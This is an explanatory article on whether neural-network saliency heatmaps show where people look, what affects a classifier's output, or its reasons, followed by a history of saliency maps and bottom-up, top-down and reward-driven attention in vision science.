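# Do neural-network saliency heatmaps show attention or causal reasons?

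## What might a heatmap over an image tell us?

A heatmap is a picture of importance scores laid over a neural network's input. When a network labels a photograph, a second procedure scores each pixel or region by how much it mattered to that label, and high scores appear in warm colours. Engineers use heatmaps to look for faults, and researchers in medical imaging use them to check whether a network responds to disease or to some artefact of the scan. A simple and widely used method from 2014 measures how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Many other methods have followed, but in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers still do not agree on what heatmaps are for.

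Suppose a network labels a photograph "bird", and the heatmap highlights the bird's head. The highlighted area might be the part of the photograph that would draw a viewer's eye. It might be the part that affected the output, so that covering the head would lower the score for "bird". Or it might show the reason for the label, which could be that the network detected a beak and an eye and output "bird" because of them. These readings are easy to confuse because all three sound right for a bird's head, but the first is about people, the second is about the network's input and output, and the third is about what happens in between.

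The term "saliency map" is easy to misread because it now has two accepted definitions: an image that highlights where people's eyes go first, and an image that highlights the regions most relevant to a machine-learning model. *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* (Rong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses it in both senses. It is clearer to use separate terms. A saliency map is the vision scientist's map of how strongly each place in a scene stands out from its surroundings. A heatmap is a picture computed from a network for one input. A gaze map is an eye-tracker record of where people actually looked.

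A saliency map does not depend on a classifier, so it cannot explain one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a user study on telling huskies from wolves in which the control group saw a saliency map for this reason. The groups that saw heatmaps computed from the classifier did better.

### Inside the classifier

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the sums, often after setting the negative ones to zero. The weights typically start out random. During training, a program runs many labelled photographs through the network and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the network produces the right label more often. A trained network is therefore a very long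 formula, and nobody has written definitions of features such as beaks into it.

The network computes a raw number, called the class score, for each possible label. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. A heatmap normally concerns one class score, such as the score for "bird". Many heatmap methods start from the gradient of that score, which is the rate at which the score changes when each pixel value changes very slightly.

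The two designs that matter most here are convolutional networks and transformers. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a large number wherever the patch under it fits a certain pattern, and its outputs form a grid called an activation map. Later layers run filters over the activation maps of earlier ones, and the maps shrink along the way. A transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and mixes information between patches in proportions that it computes afresh for every image.

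A network's design limits how much detail a heatmap can show. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared networks on bird photographs 448 pixels square. The convolutional network's heatmaps came from a 14 by 14 grid, and the transformer's from a 28 by 28 grid. Each cell of the coarser grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a smooth highlight over a bird's head may be an enlargement of three or four cells, too coarse to separate the beak from the eye.

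### What would refute each reading

The reading about a viewer's eye is the easiest to check. We can show people the photograph and record their eye movements, and if they look mainly at the wing, the reading is wrong. Rong and colleagues found a case much like this when they tracked the eyes of 25 people, none of them bird experts, on photographs of 200 species. Participants first compared two similar species for as long as they liked, then had three seconds to say which of the two a new photograph showed. For one bird with a yellow head and white feathers on a black wing, the network's heatmaps mainly highlighted the head, while people looked at the white feathers. But these people were looking for a difference between two species, and someone leafing through a magazine might well have looked at the head. To be testable, the reading therefore has to specify what the viewer is trying to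 do.

A mismatch between where people look and what a heatmap marks is weak evidence about whether the heatmap is right about the network. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents a heatmap method for models that take images and text, includes examples where people looked at the players on a court and the heatmap marked the court's surface and lines. The model still answered correctly, and it may have used the court, which is decent evidence of which sport is being played.

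Agreement with human gaze is also an unreliable guide to what a network relied on. Stefani and colleagues measured the correlation between heatmaps and gaze maps for three networks on the bird photographs (1 is a perfect match). It was about 0.74 for the convolutional network, 0.60 for the transformer and 0.13 for a newer design called Mamba, although all three identified the right species 84 to 88 per cent of the time. Each design had its own heatmap methods, so the low figure could be due to the Mamba network or to the method that drew its heatmaps. The researchers call the gaze data "ground truth", which is fair for where people look but not for what the network relied on. They also warn that resembling people does not make a network and its heatmap method better.

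To refute the second reading, cover the head and run the network again. The measure is a subtraction:

difference made by a region = class score for the original image − class score with that region replaced by a baseline

The baseline is a reference value, such as black or grey, that stands for "nothing here". In an invented example, the score for "bird" is 9.0 on the original photograph, 8.9 with a grey patch over the head, and 5.0 with a patch of the same size over the wing. Covering the head alone therefore makes almost no difference to the score, even if the heatmap highlights it strongly.

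*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a test of this sort that a heatmap passed. The heatmaps for its hand-sign recognition network came from Grad-CAM, a popular method for convolutional networks. The researchers deleted pixels step by step, starting with those Grad-CAM rated highest, and tracked the probability of the predicted sign. A smaller area under the resulting curve means the probability fell sooner. The area was 0.081 in Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 in random order. For that network, the highlighted region mattered more than randomly chosen pixels, which supports the second reading but doesn't settle the third.

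The third reading is harder to test. Covering the head might lower the score because the network responds to any small round shape against a plain sky, whether or not it has a beak or an eye. Testing for this would require painting out the beak and the eye while keeping the head's outline and colour. If the score did not change, the beak and the eye were not the reason for the label, even though the head as a whole affected it.

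An easier check is to compute the heatmap for a plainly wrong label. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints two heatmaps of the same dog photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. If the highlighted areas gave the reason for "husky", they would give the reason for "flute" just as well. Rudin grants that a heatmap can help show which parts of an image a classifier leaves out. She objects that it doesn't show how the network uses the rest, and that researchers hide this problem by printing heatmaps only for the correct label.

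The reason for a classification also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Elisha and colleagues point out that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" are different questions. Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu without helping to explain why the network output "dog" rather than "cat". Similarly, a beak is a good reason for choosing "bird" over "bat" but a poor one for choosing "sparrow" over "finch". A heatmap that highlights the bird's head does not show which of these comparisons it explains.

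Heatmaps can also highlight what stands out in an image rather than what the network has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs, so it helped predict the answer. In another, it appeared on half the photographs of each animal, so it didn't help. The third had no watermark. The networks from the first condition used the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on photographs like those they were trained on, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

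The heatmaps differed little between networks for which the watermark had been a useful hint in training and the others, although a heatmap that reflected learning should have marked the watermark much more strongly for the first group. Across five heatmap methods, the watermark's presence in the test image accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance its area received, while its usefulness in training accounted for 3 per cent at most. An edge-detecting filter, which has no access to the network, produced similar pictures.

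This weakens the third reading more than the second. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test photographs had one (0.87 against 0.90), so the watermark presumably shifted some of their outputs. A heatmap that marked the watermark as affecting the output was therefore not clearly wrong. But it would mislead anyone who concluded from it that the network had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog.

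### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) provides terms for this kind of failure. The paper is about networks that process language, but the terms also apply to images. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it represents the process that led to the network's output. For a heatmap, this means how accurately it shows what the output depends on. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) still calls this distinction foundational to interpretability research.

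Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a very clean example of a plausible but unfaithful heatmap. They took a standard convolutional network, whose last convolutional layer produced activation maps of 14 rows, and fixed at zero every weight leading from the bottom nine rows to the rest of the network. Filters near the boundary of these rows still draw on pixels from below it, so only a strip along the bottom of the photograph, 24 per cent of the image, had no influence on the output. The network still worked well, with the right label among its top five guesses 87 per cent of the time.

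Changing the pixels in that strip cannot alter any class score, yet Grad-CAM highlighted parts of it. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation map by a single coefficient, which is an average over the whole map. A filter that matters in the upper rows therefore also highlights whatever it responds to in the lower rows, even though nothing there reaches the output. If such a photograph has one bird at the top and another at the bottom, the heatmap may highlight both. Most people would find that heatmap convincing, but on the second reading it is false, because the network is built so that the lower bird cannot affect the score.

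Jacovi and Goldberg's main practical point is that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by eye, since if they already understood the network they would not need the explanation. They also reject testing faithfulness by whether an explanation helps its users. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the network is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words did not affect the output. Unfaithful explanations are most dangerous when the stakes are high. A judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than one who gets no explanation.

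Plausibility has nonetheless strongly influenced the field. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reproduces a row of heatmaps for one photograph of a bird. The plain gradient gives a noisy scatter of dots, and the later methods give cleaner pictures. She notes that the papers introducing those methods evaluated them by visual inspection, because there was no known right answer to compare with. A cleaner picture of a bird looks more plausible, but it may not be more faithful.

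Even a well-made heatmap rests on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. Suppose the head alone would be enough for "bird", and so would the wing. Covering either one leaves the score high, so the covering test gives both a difference near zero, even though covering both would ruin the score. A heatmap with one number per region can't show that either region would be enough. For the same reason, covering a single patch gives weaker evidence against the second reading than it first appears to.

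Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find some input on which a given explanation method fails, because every explanation simplifies. They therefore see little value in refuting methods one by one, and would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular network, task or kind of input. Rudin starts from nearly the same premise, that a perfectly faithful explanation would just be the network itself, but she argues that people making high-stakes decisions should give up opaque networks and use models simple enough to read directly. Her advice is hardest to follow with images. She concedes that deep networks bring major gains there and that interpretability is much harder to define, but she holds that designers can build some forms of it into an image classifier without losing accuracy.

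## Where did the saliency map come from in research on human vision?

Vision scientists proposed the saliency map in the 1980s, some thirty years before heatmaps of image classifiers became common, to help explain attention in people and other animals. The eyes take in far more than the brain can examine in detail, so the brain selects some of it for further processing. Psychologists call this selection "attention." The saliency map is one proposal for how the brain decides where attention goes next when only the scene guides it.

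### Why some targets pop out

The proposal grew out of experiments on visual search, in which a person looks for one item (the target) among others (the distractors). *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) argued that vision works in two stages. The visual system first registers simple features, such as colour and the orientation of lines, automatically and across the whole scene at once. It then combines the features at each place into an object, which requires attention to move from place to place. If so, a red letter among green ones should be quick to find however many green ones there are. A target that differs only in its combination of features should take longer to find with each added distractor, because attention has to move from item to item.

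In Treisman and Gelade's first experiment, six people looked at cards showing 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The distractors were brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition the target was a green T, which shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the Ts. In the other it was either a blue letter or an S, so a single feature was enough to identify it. Each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the search for a green T, but only 3.1 milliseconds to the search for a blue letter or an S. Straight lines fitted to the search times give about 1.26 seconds for finding a green T on a card of 30 letters and 0.54 seconds for finding one of the other targets.

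When the card contained no green T, each letter added 67.1 milliseconds, a little over twice as much. This is roughly what we would expect if people checked the letters one at a time and stopped at the target, since on average they would find it about halfway through.

On cards with a single letter, people responded to a green T as quickly as to the other targets, which suggests that a green T isn't just harder to see. Treisman and Gelade also ran a search for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. This search was slower on average than the search for green Ts, and some responses took as long as three seconds. But response times did not rise in a straight line with the number of ellipses, so a search can be hard without going item by item.

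The sharp division between the two kinds of search has not held up so well. Later experimenters found that people can quickly pick out some combinations of features, including some that involve movement, and that there are search tasks of every difficulty in between. But pop-out is a reliable effect, and any theory of what draws attention has to explain it.

### One map of conspicuity

Feature-integration theory explains what attention does once it reaches a place, but not why it goes there first. Koch and Ullman (1984) took up that question in an MIT memo, *Selecting one Among the Many*, and in a 1985 journal paper. They wanted to define an "interesting" place without assuming that the brain had already recognised what was there.

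They proposed that a place is conspicuous when it contrasts with its surroundings. In their scheme, the brain has a separate map for each simple feature, such as colour, orientation or direction of movement, and neighbouring places in the scene are neighbours on every map. Nearby units on a map inhibit one another, so a red blob is more conspicuous among green blobs than among other red ones. A further map, which they called the saliency map, combines the feature maps into a single measure of how conspicuous each place is, so a red spot can be compared with a moving one.

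A "winner-take-all" network then finds the highest value on the saliency map. If x is the activity at a place, the network's output for that place is:

output = f(x) if x is the largest value on the map, and 0 otherwise

where f can be any increasing function. Finding a maximum is trivial for a computer, but Koch and Ullman needed a method that neurons could plausibly carry out. Simple networks in which every unit inhibits every other one tend to oscillate when there are more than two units. They proposed a knockout tournament instead. Units compare their activity in small groups, the strongest in each group goes through to the next round, and a second set of units traces the overall winner back to its place on the map. For a million inputs compared ten at a time, this takes six rounds up and six back down. Since neurons respond within milliseconds, twelve steps fit broadly with the 30 to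 50 milliseconds that people seem to need to shift their attention.

Only the features at the winning place go on to the later stages that recognise objects. The winner's activity on the map then fades, and the next most conspicuous place wins. Without this inhibition, attention would stay in one place until the scene changed. Koch and Ullman also suggested that attention is more likely to move to places that are nearby or have similar features, because the parts of an object tend to lie close together and look alike. They argued that simple parts compatible with known anatomy could shift attention in this way, but did not insist that the brain contains this particular network.

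### From a photograph to a saliency map

In *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (1998), Itti, Koch and Niebur turned the scheme into a program that takes a colour photograph and produces a sequence of places to inspect. The program first makes eight smaller copies of the photograph, each half the width and height of the one before. The original and its copies form nine scales, numbered 0 to 8. One pixel at scale 2 covers 4 by 4 pixels of the original, and one pixel at scale 5 covers 32 by 32.

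The program then compares fine copies with coarse ones:

centre-surround difference = |value at the fine scale − value at the coarse scale|

The fine pixel represents a small spot, and the coarse pixel represents the area around it. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a white button on a dark coat might give 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, while a point in the middle of a white wall gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. A large bright area therefore produces a response only near its edges. Itti and colleagues chose this operation because neurons in the retina and the first visual areas of the brain respond in much the same way.

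The program compares each of the centre scales, 2, 3 and 4, with the copies three and four scales coarser. That makes six pairs of scales, and so six feature maps for brightness. Colour has two contrasts, red against green and blue against yellow, which makes 12 maps. Orientation has four angles, which makes 24, for a total of 42 feature maps.

Simply adding the 42 maps would not work, because an object that stands out strongly in two or three of them could disappear under clutter from the rest. The program therefore favours maps with one outstanding peak, in a step called normalization. It rescales every map so that its values run from 0 to the same maximum, M, and then multiplies the whole map by a factor:

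factor = (M − average height of the map's other local peaks)²

A local peak is a point that is higher than its neighbours. Suppose M, the height of a map's highest peak, is 10. If the other peaks average 2, the factor is (10 − 2)² = 64. If they average 9, the factor is (10 − 9)² = 1. A map of one red flower in a green field might get a factor of 64, and a map of a field full of red flowers a factor of 1. The rule is crude, because a map with exactly two peaks of height 10 gets a factor of zero, although two red cups on a white table are both easy to see. Itti and colleagues presented it as a rough and fast stand-in for the way neighbouring neurons inhibit one another.

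The program next adds the normalized maps within each kind of feature, which leaves three "conspicuity maps", one each for brightness, colour and orientation. It normalizes these three in turn and averages them:

input to the saliency map = ⅓ × (normalized brightness + normalized colour + normalized orientation)

Itti and colleagues kept the three apart until this point because they assumed that similar features compete, while different kinds of feature contribute independently. The resulting map has one value for every block of 16 by 16 pixels, so a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels gives a map of 40 by 30. This is about as coarse as the heatmaps of the bird classifiers that Stefani and colleagues compared.

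Finally, simulated neurons accumulate these values over time and compete, and the winner sets the focus of attention, a disc whose radius is one sixth of the image's shorter side. The program then suppresses that place for 500 to 900 simulated milliseconds, and the focus jumps to the next. Psychologists call this suppression inhibition of return. In one photograph, the program first selected an orange telephone box, which stood out strongly on the colour map.

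The program needs only the image, not a class label, so retraining a classifier cannot change its map. The map's highest point determines what the model passes on for recognition, so altering the map would alter what the rest of the system receives. Deleting a classifier's heatmap, by contrast, would not change the network's answer.

### What the 1998 tests showed

Itti and colleagues first tried the program on search displays like those of Treisman and Gelade. When the target had a unique colour, brightness, size or orientation, the program always selected it first, regardless of the number of distractors. When the target was the only red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones, the search time rose linearly with the number of distractors. Both results match human behaviour. The second is less impressive because the program has no map for combinations of features, so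 no bar stands out and the focus presumably moves from bar to bar until it lands on the target.

Itti and colleagues acknowledged that the program's results were harder to judge on photographs, because there is no agreed answer to which places are most salient. They reported that most of the places it selected were objects of interest, such as faces, flags and vehicles. Reinagel and Zador had recorded people's eye movements over greyscale photographs and found that the places people looked at had more spatial-frequency content (roughly, fine detail and texture) than random places. Itti and colleagues measured this content at the places their program selected in 258 photographs of traffic signs, a red drinks can and emergency triangles. The first place selected had 2.5 times the average content, and the eighth had 1.6 times.

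They warned that the program's path was not necessarily similar to human eye movements. The warning was justified, since they did not compare the program's choices with anyone's gaze on those photographs, and many other rules would also favour detailed places. They did show that the program did more than detect detail. The eighth place it selected had on average only 55 per cent as much detail as the most detailed place in the image, and evenly speckled areas, which are full of detail, had low saliency because no part of them differed from the rest.

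The model is also limited to the features its designers gave it. It does not detect motion, and a shape such as a T-junction cannot pop out because no feature map responds to it. The model also does not account for the viewer's goal.

### Which part of the brain could hold the map?

If the saliency map is a real mechanism, it should be somewhere in the brain. Koch and Ullman suggested it was in either the relay station between the eye and the cortex or the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many later researchers favoured areas further forward in the brain, arguing that saliency can come from any feature, whereas V1 neurons respond to particular ones.

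Li Zhaoping, a vision scientist then at University College London, argued that V1 can still hold the saliency map. Zhaoping and Zhe (2015), in *Primary Visual Cortex as a Saliency Map*, define the saliency of a place as the strongest response that any V1 neuron gives to it, relative to the strongest responses to other places. The feature that the neuron prefers, such as red or vertical, does not matter. On this account, the brain can read saliency directly from the level of activity in V1, without having to add up feature maps into a master map.

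Saliency arises because nearby neurons that prefer similar features suppress one another. If one vertical bar appears among horizontal bars, the neurons responding to the horizontal bars suppress one another but not the neuron responding to the vertical bar. Zhaoping and May (2007), in *Psychophysical Tests of the Hypothesis of a Bottom-Up Saliency Map*, also apply the hypothesis to conjunctions of features. A red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical bars has low saliency, because neurons responding to the other red bars suppress those responding to its color, and neurons responding to the other vertical bars suppress those responding to its orientation.

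Many V1 neurons respond more to one eye than to the other, but neurons elsewhere in the cortex hardly distinguish between the eyes. The hypothesis therefore led to the surprising prediction that an item shown to the left eye should be salient if all the others are shown to the right eye, even though it looks no different from them. Experiments confirmed this, finding that people often looked at such an item first even though they were searching for another item that looked plainly different. An area that does not register which eye a signal came from probably could not produce this effect on its own.

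Zhaoping and Zhe then derived a numerical prediction. In a simplified V1, some neurons respond only to colour and the others only to orientation. The saliency of a bar that is unique in both depends only on the stronger of its two responses, so people should find it as fast as they would using the faster feature alone. If a person would take 500 milliseconds to find the bar by colour alone and 600 by orientation alone, the predicted time for the doubly unique bar is 500. If the brain added the two responses together, the search could take less than 500. The actual calculation is longer because the responses of real V1 neurons vary from trial to trial and some neurons respond to two features at once. Zhaoping and Zhe used it to predict the full distribution of search times for a bar unique in colour, orientation and direction of movement from the times for bars unique in only one or two of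 these features, with no adjustable parameters. The prediction matched the human data, but it assumes that V1 has no neurons tuned to all three features at once.

There is also evidence for a map in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. In *Superior colliculus neurons encode a visual saliency map during free viewing*, White, Berg and colleagues (2017) recorded from neurons there while monkeys watched videos of natural scenes, and a computational saliency model predicted the neurons' activity well. This does not rule out V1, because the superior colliculus receives direct connections from V1 and, on Zhaoping's account, uses the V1 map to move the eyes. *Parallel Advantage*, a more recent paper, supports the V1 hypothesis but describes the neural basis of stimulus-driven attention as "still hotly debated".

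### From explaining attention to predicting gaze

Engineers could use a saliency map to help compress images or lay out a page if it predicted where people would look, whether or not it resembled anything in the brain. Models based on contrast predicted this poorly. Kümmerer, Theis and Bethge (2014) noted in *Deep Gaze I* that the best existing models captured only about a third of what could be predicted about where people look in photographs. People look at objects, especially faces, and a face may not contrast strongly with its surroundings.

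Their remedy was to borrow features from a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in more than a million photographs. They left its weights as they were and removed the final layers, which produce the class scores. They then took 256 activation maps from the last convolutional layer and looked for the weighted sum that best matched recorded fixations, the places where people's eyes had paused:

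score at a place = blurred weighted sum of the 256 maps + a bonus for being near the centre

The bonus is there because people tend to look towards the middle of a picture whatever it shows. A final step converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one over the image. Fifteen people's fixations on 463 photographs were enough to fit the weights.

Kümmerer and his co-authors measured, in bits per fixation, how much better the model predicted fixations than a baseline based only on people's general tendency to look at certain parts of any picture. A gain of one bit means that the model gives the places where people looked, on average, twice the probability that the baseline does. They then divided this gain by that of a "gold standard", which predicts each person's fixations from those of other people looking at the same photograph. The best earlier model scored 34 per cent on this measure,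 and Deep Gaze I scored 56 per cent. Its most heavily weighted feature responded to faces, and the next to text. The third responded to whatever stood out in an image, including the target in a search display, so something like pop-out still helped prediction. *DeepGaze II* (2016) reached 87 per cent.

Such a model combines a neural network's activation maps using weights that come from human eye movements, and the class scores play no part. A highlighted face is evidence that people will look at the face, not that the original network used it to choose a label. The model's output is easy to confuse with a heatmap because both come from a network's internal activity and highlight faces and objects in warm colours.

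The field's aim had since changed. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025), Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge observed that among computer-vision researchers "saliency denotes whatever predicts where people look". They tested how well such predictions carry over between five collections of eye-tracking data. A model trained on one collection and tested on another lost more than 40 per cent of the information gain achieved by a model trained on all five. Even after training on the four other collections, 58 per cent of that loss remained.

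Most of the remaining loss came from simple differences between the collections. The model has fewer than 20 settings that vary between collections, including how strongly people favour the centre, how large an object must be to attract a look, and how widely fixations scatter around it. Adjusting only these settings to a new collection recovered 76 per cent of the remaining loss, and about 50 images were nearly enough. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge think that many of the settings reflect the conditions of the experiment more than the photographs. For example, the time each picture stays on the screen affects how strongly gaze concentrates on the most attractive places.

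The older and newer meanings of saliency differ in what they depend on. The 1998 program needs only the image, but a good prediction of gaze must also account for how people viewed the image. Two laboratories could correctly report different gaze maps for the same photograph, even if they didn't give their viewers different tasks.

The 2025 model also outperformed the usual gold standard on several collections, with an average gain of 1.03 bits per fixation against the standard's 0.995. No model can outperform a perfect standard, so this one must be too low, and earlier scores such as 87 per cent may have made the problem look closer to solved than it was. The model still made some basic mistakes. In one picture, it missed a broken circle that people looked at, the kind of simple visual oddity that the first saliency maps were meant to catch.

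## What do bottom-up and top-down attention mean, and does the distinction hold?

A driver can keep her eyes on the car ahead while attending to a cyclist at the edge of her view. Even a perfect prediction of where people look would therefore miss some of what they attend to, so psychologists also measure how attention affects the speed and accuracy of people's responses.

Woodman (2026) points out in *Visual attention* that most cognitive scientists use "attention" to mean only the selection of some information at the expense of the rest. In everyday speech, paying attention often means staying alert. Search times reflect the brain's limited capacity. When people look for a target that combines two features, like Treisman and Gelade's green T, each extra object typically adds 10 to 50 milliseconds to the search.

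Recordings from monkeys show one source of this limit. Woodman describes a neuron in V4, an intermediate visual area, that fires rapidly for a red vertical bar and slowly for a green horizontal one. The neuron responds to a fairly large patch of the scene, and when both bars fall inside that patch, it fires at roughly the average of the two rates, so its firing no longer signals to other neurons which features are present. But when the monkey searches the same image for the red bar, the neuron fires almost as if the red bar were alone, and when the monkey searches it for the green bar, the rate drops.

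### Attention without eye movements

The psychologist Michael Posner's cueing task is a standard way to measure such selection in people. *The reliability paradox* describes a typical version. Participants keep their eyes on the centre of a screen, between two boxes. An arrow points to one box, and 300 to 600 milliseconds later an X appears in one of the two. Participants press a key as soon as they see it. The arrow points to the correct box on 80 per cent of the 640 trials, and participants know this.

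Other versions include a neutral cue, which gives no information about location. This makes it possible to separate two effects, which *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between genes and reflexive attention* defines as follows:

benefit = response time after a neutral cue − response time after a valid cue

cost = response time after an invalid cue − response time after a neutral cue

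Suppose a person takes 300 milliseconds to respond after a neutral cue, 270 when the arrow is right and 340 when it is wrong. The right arrow speeds up the response by 30 milliseconds and the wrong one slows it by 40. Together, the speedup and the slowdown are evidence of selection, because a cue that only made people more alert would speed up their responses wherever the X appeared.

These figures are averages over many trials. *Where Is Your Attention?* looked at single trials in a version that used another person's gaze as the cue, and found clear benefits and costs on fewer than half of them. The average effect may therefore come from a minority of trials. But the study counted only responses that differed from the person's neutral average by more than one standard deviation, and a small shift of attention could easily have a smaller effect than that.

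Participants keep their eyes still in the cueing task, so it measures covert attention, which shifts without eye movement. A gaze map records only overt attention, which moves with the eyes, so it can't show that a person ignored a place they never looked at.

### Stimulus and goal

Bottom-up attention is selection driven by properties of the stimulus, whatever the viewer's goal. Showing that it exists requires a stimulus that people have good reason to ignore. In *Visual Selection*, Theeuwes (2018) describes a task he developed for this purpose in the early 1990s. People look for an item with a unique shape, such as the only diamond among circles. On some trials, one of the circles also has a unique colour. That circle is never the target, so attending to it can only slow people down, yet they take longer to find the diamond when the odd-coloured circle is present. The delay disappears when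 the odd colour is less conspicuous.

Top-down attention is selection driven by the viewer's current goal or task. Posner's arrow is the classic example, although some researchers suspect that an arrow shifts attention automatically. To rule this out, Theeuwes and Van der Burg replaced the arrow with a number from a clock face, such as 9 for left or 12 for top. People still detected targets better at the indicated place. The shape of a 9 doesn't point left, so they must have understood the cue and acted on it.

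The two kinds of attention also differ in speed and duration. Theeuwes writes that attention takes about 100 milliseconds to shift towards something that suddenly appears, and 200 to 300 milliseconds to shift deliberately. According to *Unraveling Causal Mechanisms of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Visuospatial Attention*, bottom-up attention typically fades within 300 milliseconds, while people can sustain top-down attention for as long as a task requires.

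The best-known demonstration that goals affect where people look comes from Alfred Yarbus, whose book on eye movements appeared in English in 1967. He recorded where a viewer looked in Ilya Repin's painting *Unexpected Visitor*, in which a man walks in on a family. *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* lists some of his instructions, such as to give the people's ages or to estimate the family's material circumstances or how long the visitor had been away. The viewer looked at different parts of the painting when given different instructions.

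*The Changing Landscape* reports that Yarbus's demonstration used a single viewer. It also describes a later study in which the task changed where people looked but not how long each fixation lasted. Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, repeated the experiment with 144 people and seven tasks. They divided the painting into seven areas and measured how each person's viewing time was split among them. The patterns resembled those Yarbus had described, and a statistical classifier could infer a person's task from them more often than by chance.

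The painting has only one saliency map, so contrast cannot explain why gaze changed with the question. Contrast may still have influenced where people looked under every question, though its influence seems small when people are busy. *Task-Dependent Eye-Movement Patterns in Viewing Art* cites studies of driving and of making tea or sandwiches, in which people looked at what the task required and ignored conspicuous but irrelevant things.

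### Selection history

In 2012, Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes called the division into bottom-up and top-down attention "a failed theoretical dichotomy". They argued that something can attract attention without standing out or serving the viewer's current goal, because the viewer has attended to it before or been rewarded for doing so (summarised in Failing and Theeuwes, *Selection history*, 2017). They proposed a third category for these effects, called selection history.

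An experiment by Hickey, Chelazzi and Theeuwes shows why they thought a third category was necessary. People searched for a target while ignoring a distractor of another colour, and earned a high or low reward on each trial. *Past rewards capture spatial attention and action choices* reports that after a high reward, they were faster if the next target had the same colour as the last one, and slower if the distractor had that colour. Wanting the reward could explain this, so in a follow-up, which Theeuwes describes, the experimenters told participants that the two colours would probably swap after every high reward. On 80 per cent of those trials, the best strategy was to look for the other colour. Participants knew this and stood to earn more by doing it, but they were still biased towards the colour that had just earned them a high reward.

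The bias can also outlast the rewards. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis first had people search for a red or green circle among circles of other colours and report the angle of a line inside it. The high reward was 5 cents and the low reward was 1 cent, according to *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior*. In a second phase, people searched without payment for the item whose shape differed from the others, and colour was irrelevant. A distractor in a previously rewarded colour still slowed the search, although it stood out no more than the other items.

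People had selected red and green over and over in the first phase, so the bias might come from repetition rather than reward, an objection that *Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* credits to Le Pelley and colleagues. Failing and Theeuwes later tested items that signalled a reward but had never been targets. *Don't let it distract you* reports that these items also interfered with search, even though participants knew that attending to them would reduce their chance of being paid. So reward seems to have an effect of its own. Even if repetition explained the whole bias, the bias would still come from past experience rather than from the stimulus or the current goal, which is all that Awh and his co-authors needed to show.

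### The priority map

A priority map is a proposed map in the brain that combines stimulus, goal and past experience to decide where attention goes next. In its simplest form, each place gets a sum:

priority = contrast with the surroundings + relevance to the current goal + effect of past selection

Attention goes to the place with the highest total. Suppose a traveller is looking for her bag at an airport. A flashing light on another carousel might score 6 + 0 + 0 = 6, and her bag 2 + 5 + 0 = 7, so she attends to the bag. If she were less intent on finding it, and its goal score fell to 3, she would attend to the light instead. The model of Itti and colleagues includes only the contrast term, so it would select the light in both cases.

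Selection history can reduce a location's priority. In an experiment by Wang and Theeuwes, a conspicuous distractor appeared in one location more often than in any other. It became less distracting there, but people also found it harder to select a target in that location. Most of them had not noticed the pattern.

A priority map has three adjustable terms, so it can fit almost any result after the fact. This makes it more useful for organising findings than as a theory that one experiment could refute. Researchers have also proposed many different brain areas as its location.

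### How much selection is deliberate?

Theeuwes went further in 2018, arguing that most visual selection is fast and automatic and that truly deliberate control is rare. Part of his case is that psychologists had mistaken an effect of repetition for top-down control. In older experiments, people found a target about 100 milliseconds faster if they knew in advance that it would be, say, an odd colour rather than an odd shape. But the same kind of target appeared throughout a block of trials, so each search could have made the next one easier without deliberate effort. When Theeuwes and his colleagues gave people a new cue before every trial, a correct cue did not help them find the target faster.

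In *The Risks of Downplaying Top-Down Control*, Sisk, Remington and Jiang (2018) replied that deliberate control can be powerful even if it is rare. They cite experiments in which people listened to one voice and ignored another. In the ignored voice, 33 per cent noticed their own name, but 80 per cent noticed new instructions if they had been warned that some might come. In comparable visual tasks, goals had twice the effect of learned regularities about where targets appear, which had a larger effect than reward. Sisk and colleagues also doubt that all these influences feed into a single map, because learned biases often fail to carry over from one task to another, as one would expect if they were habits of searching.

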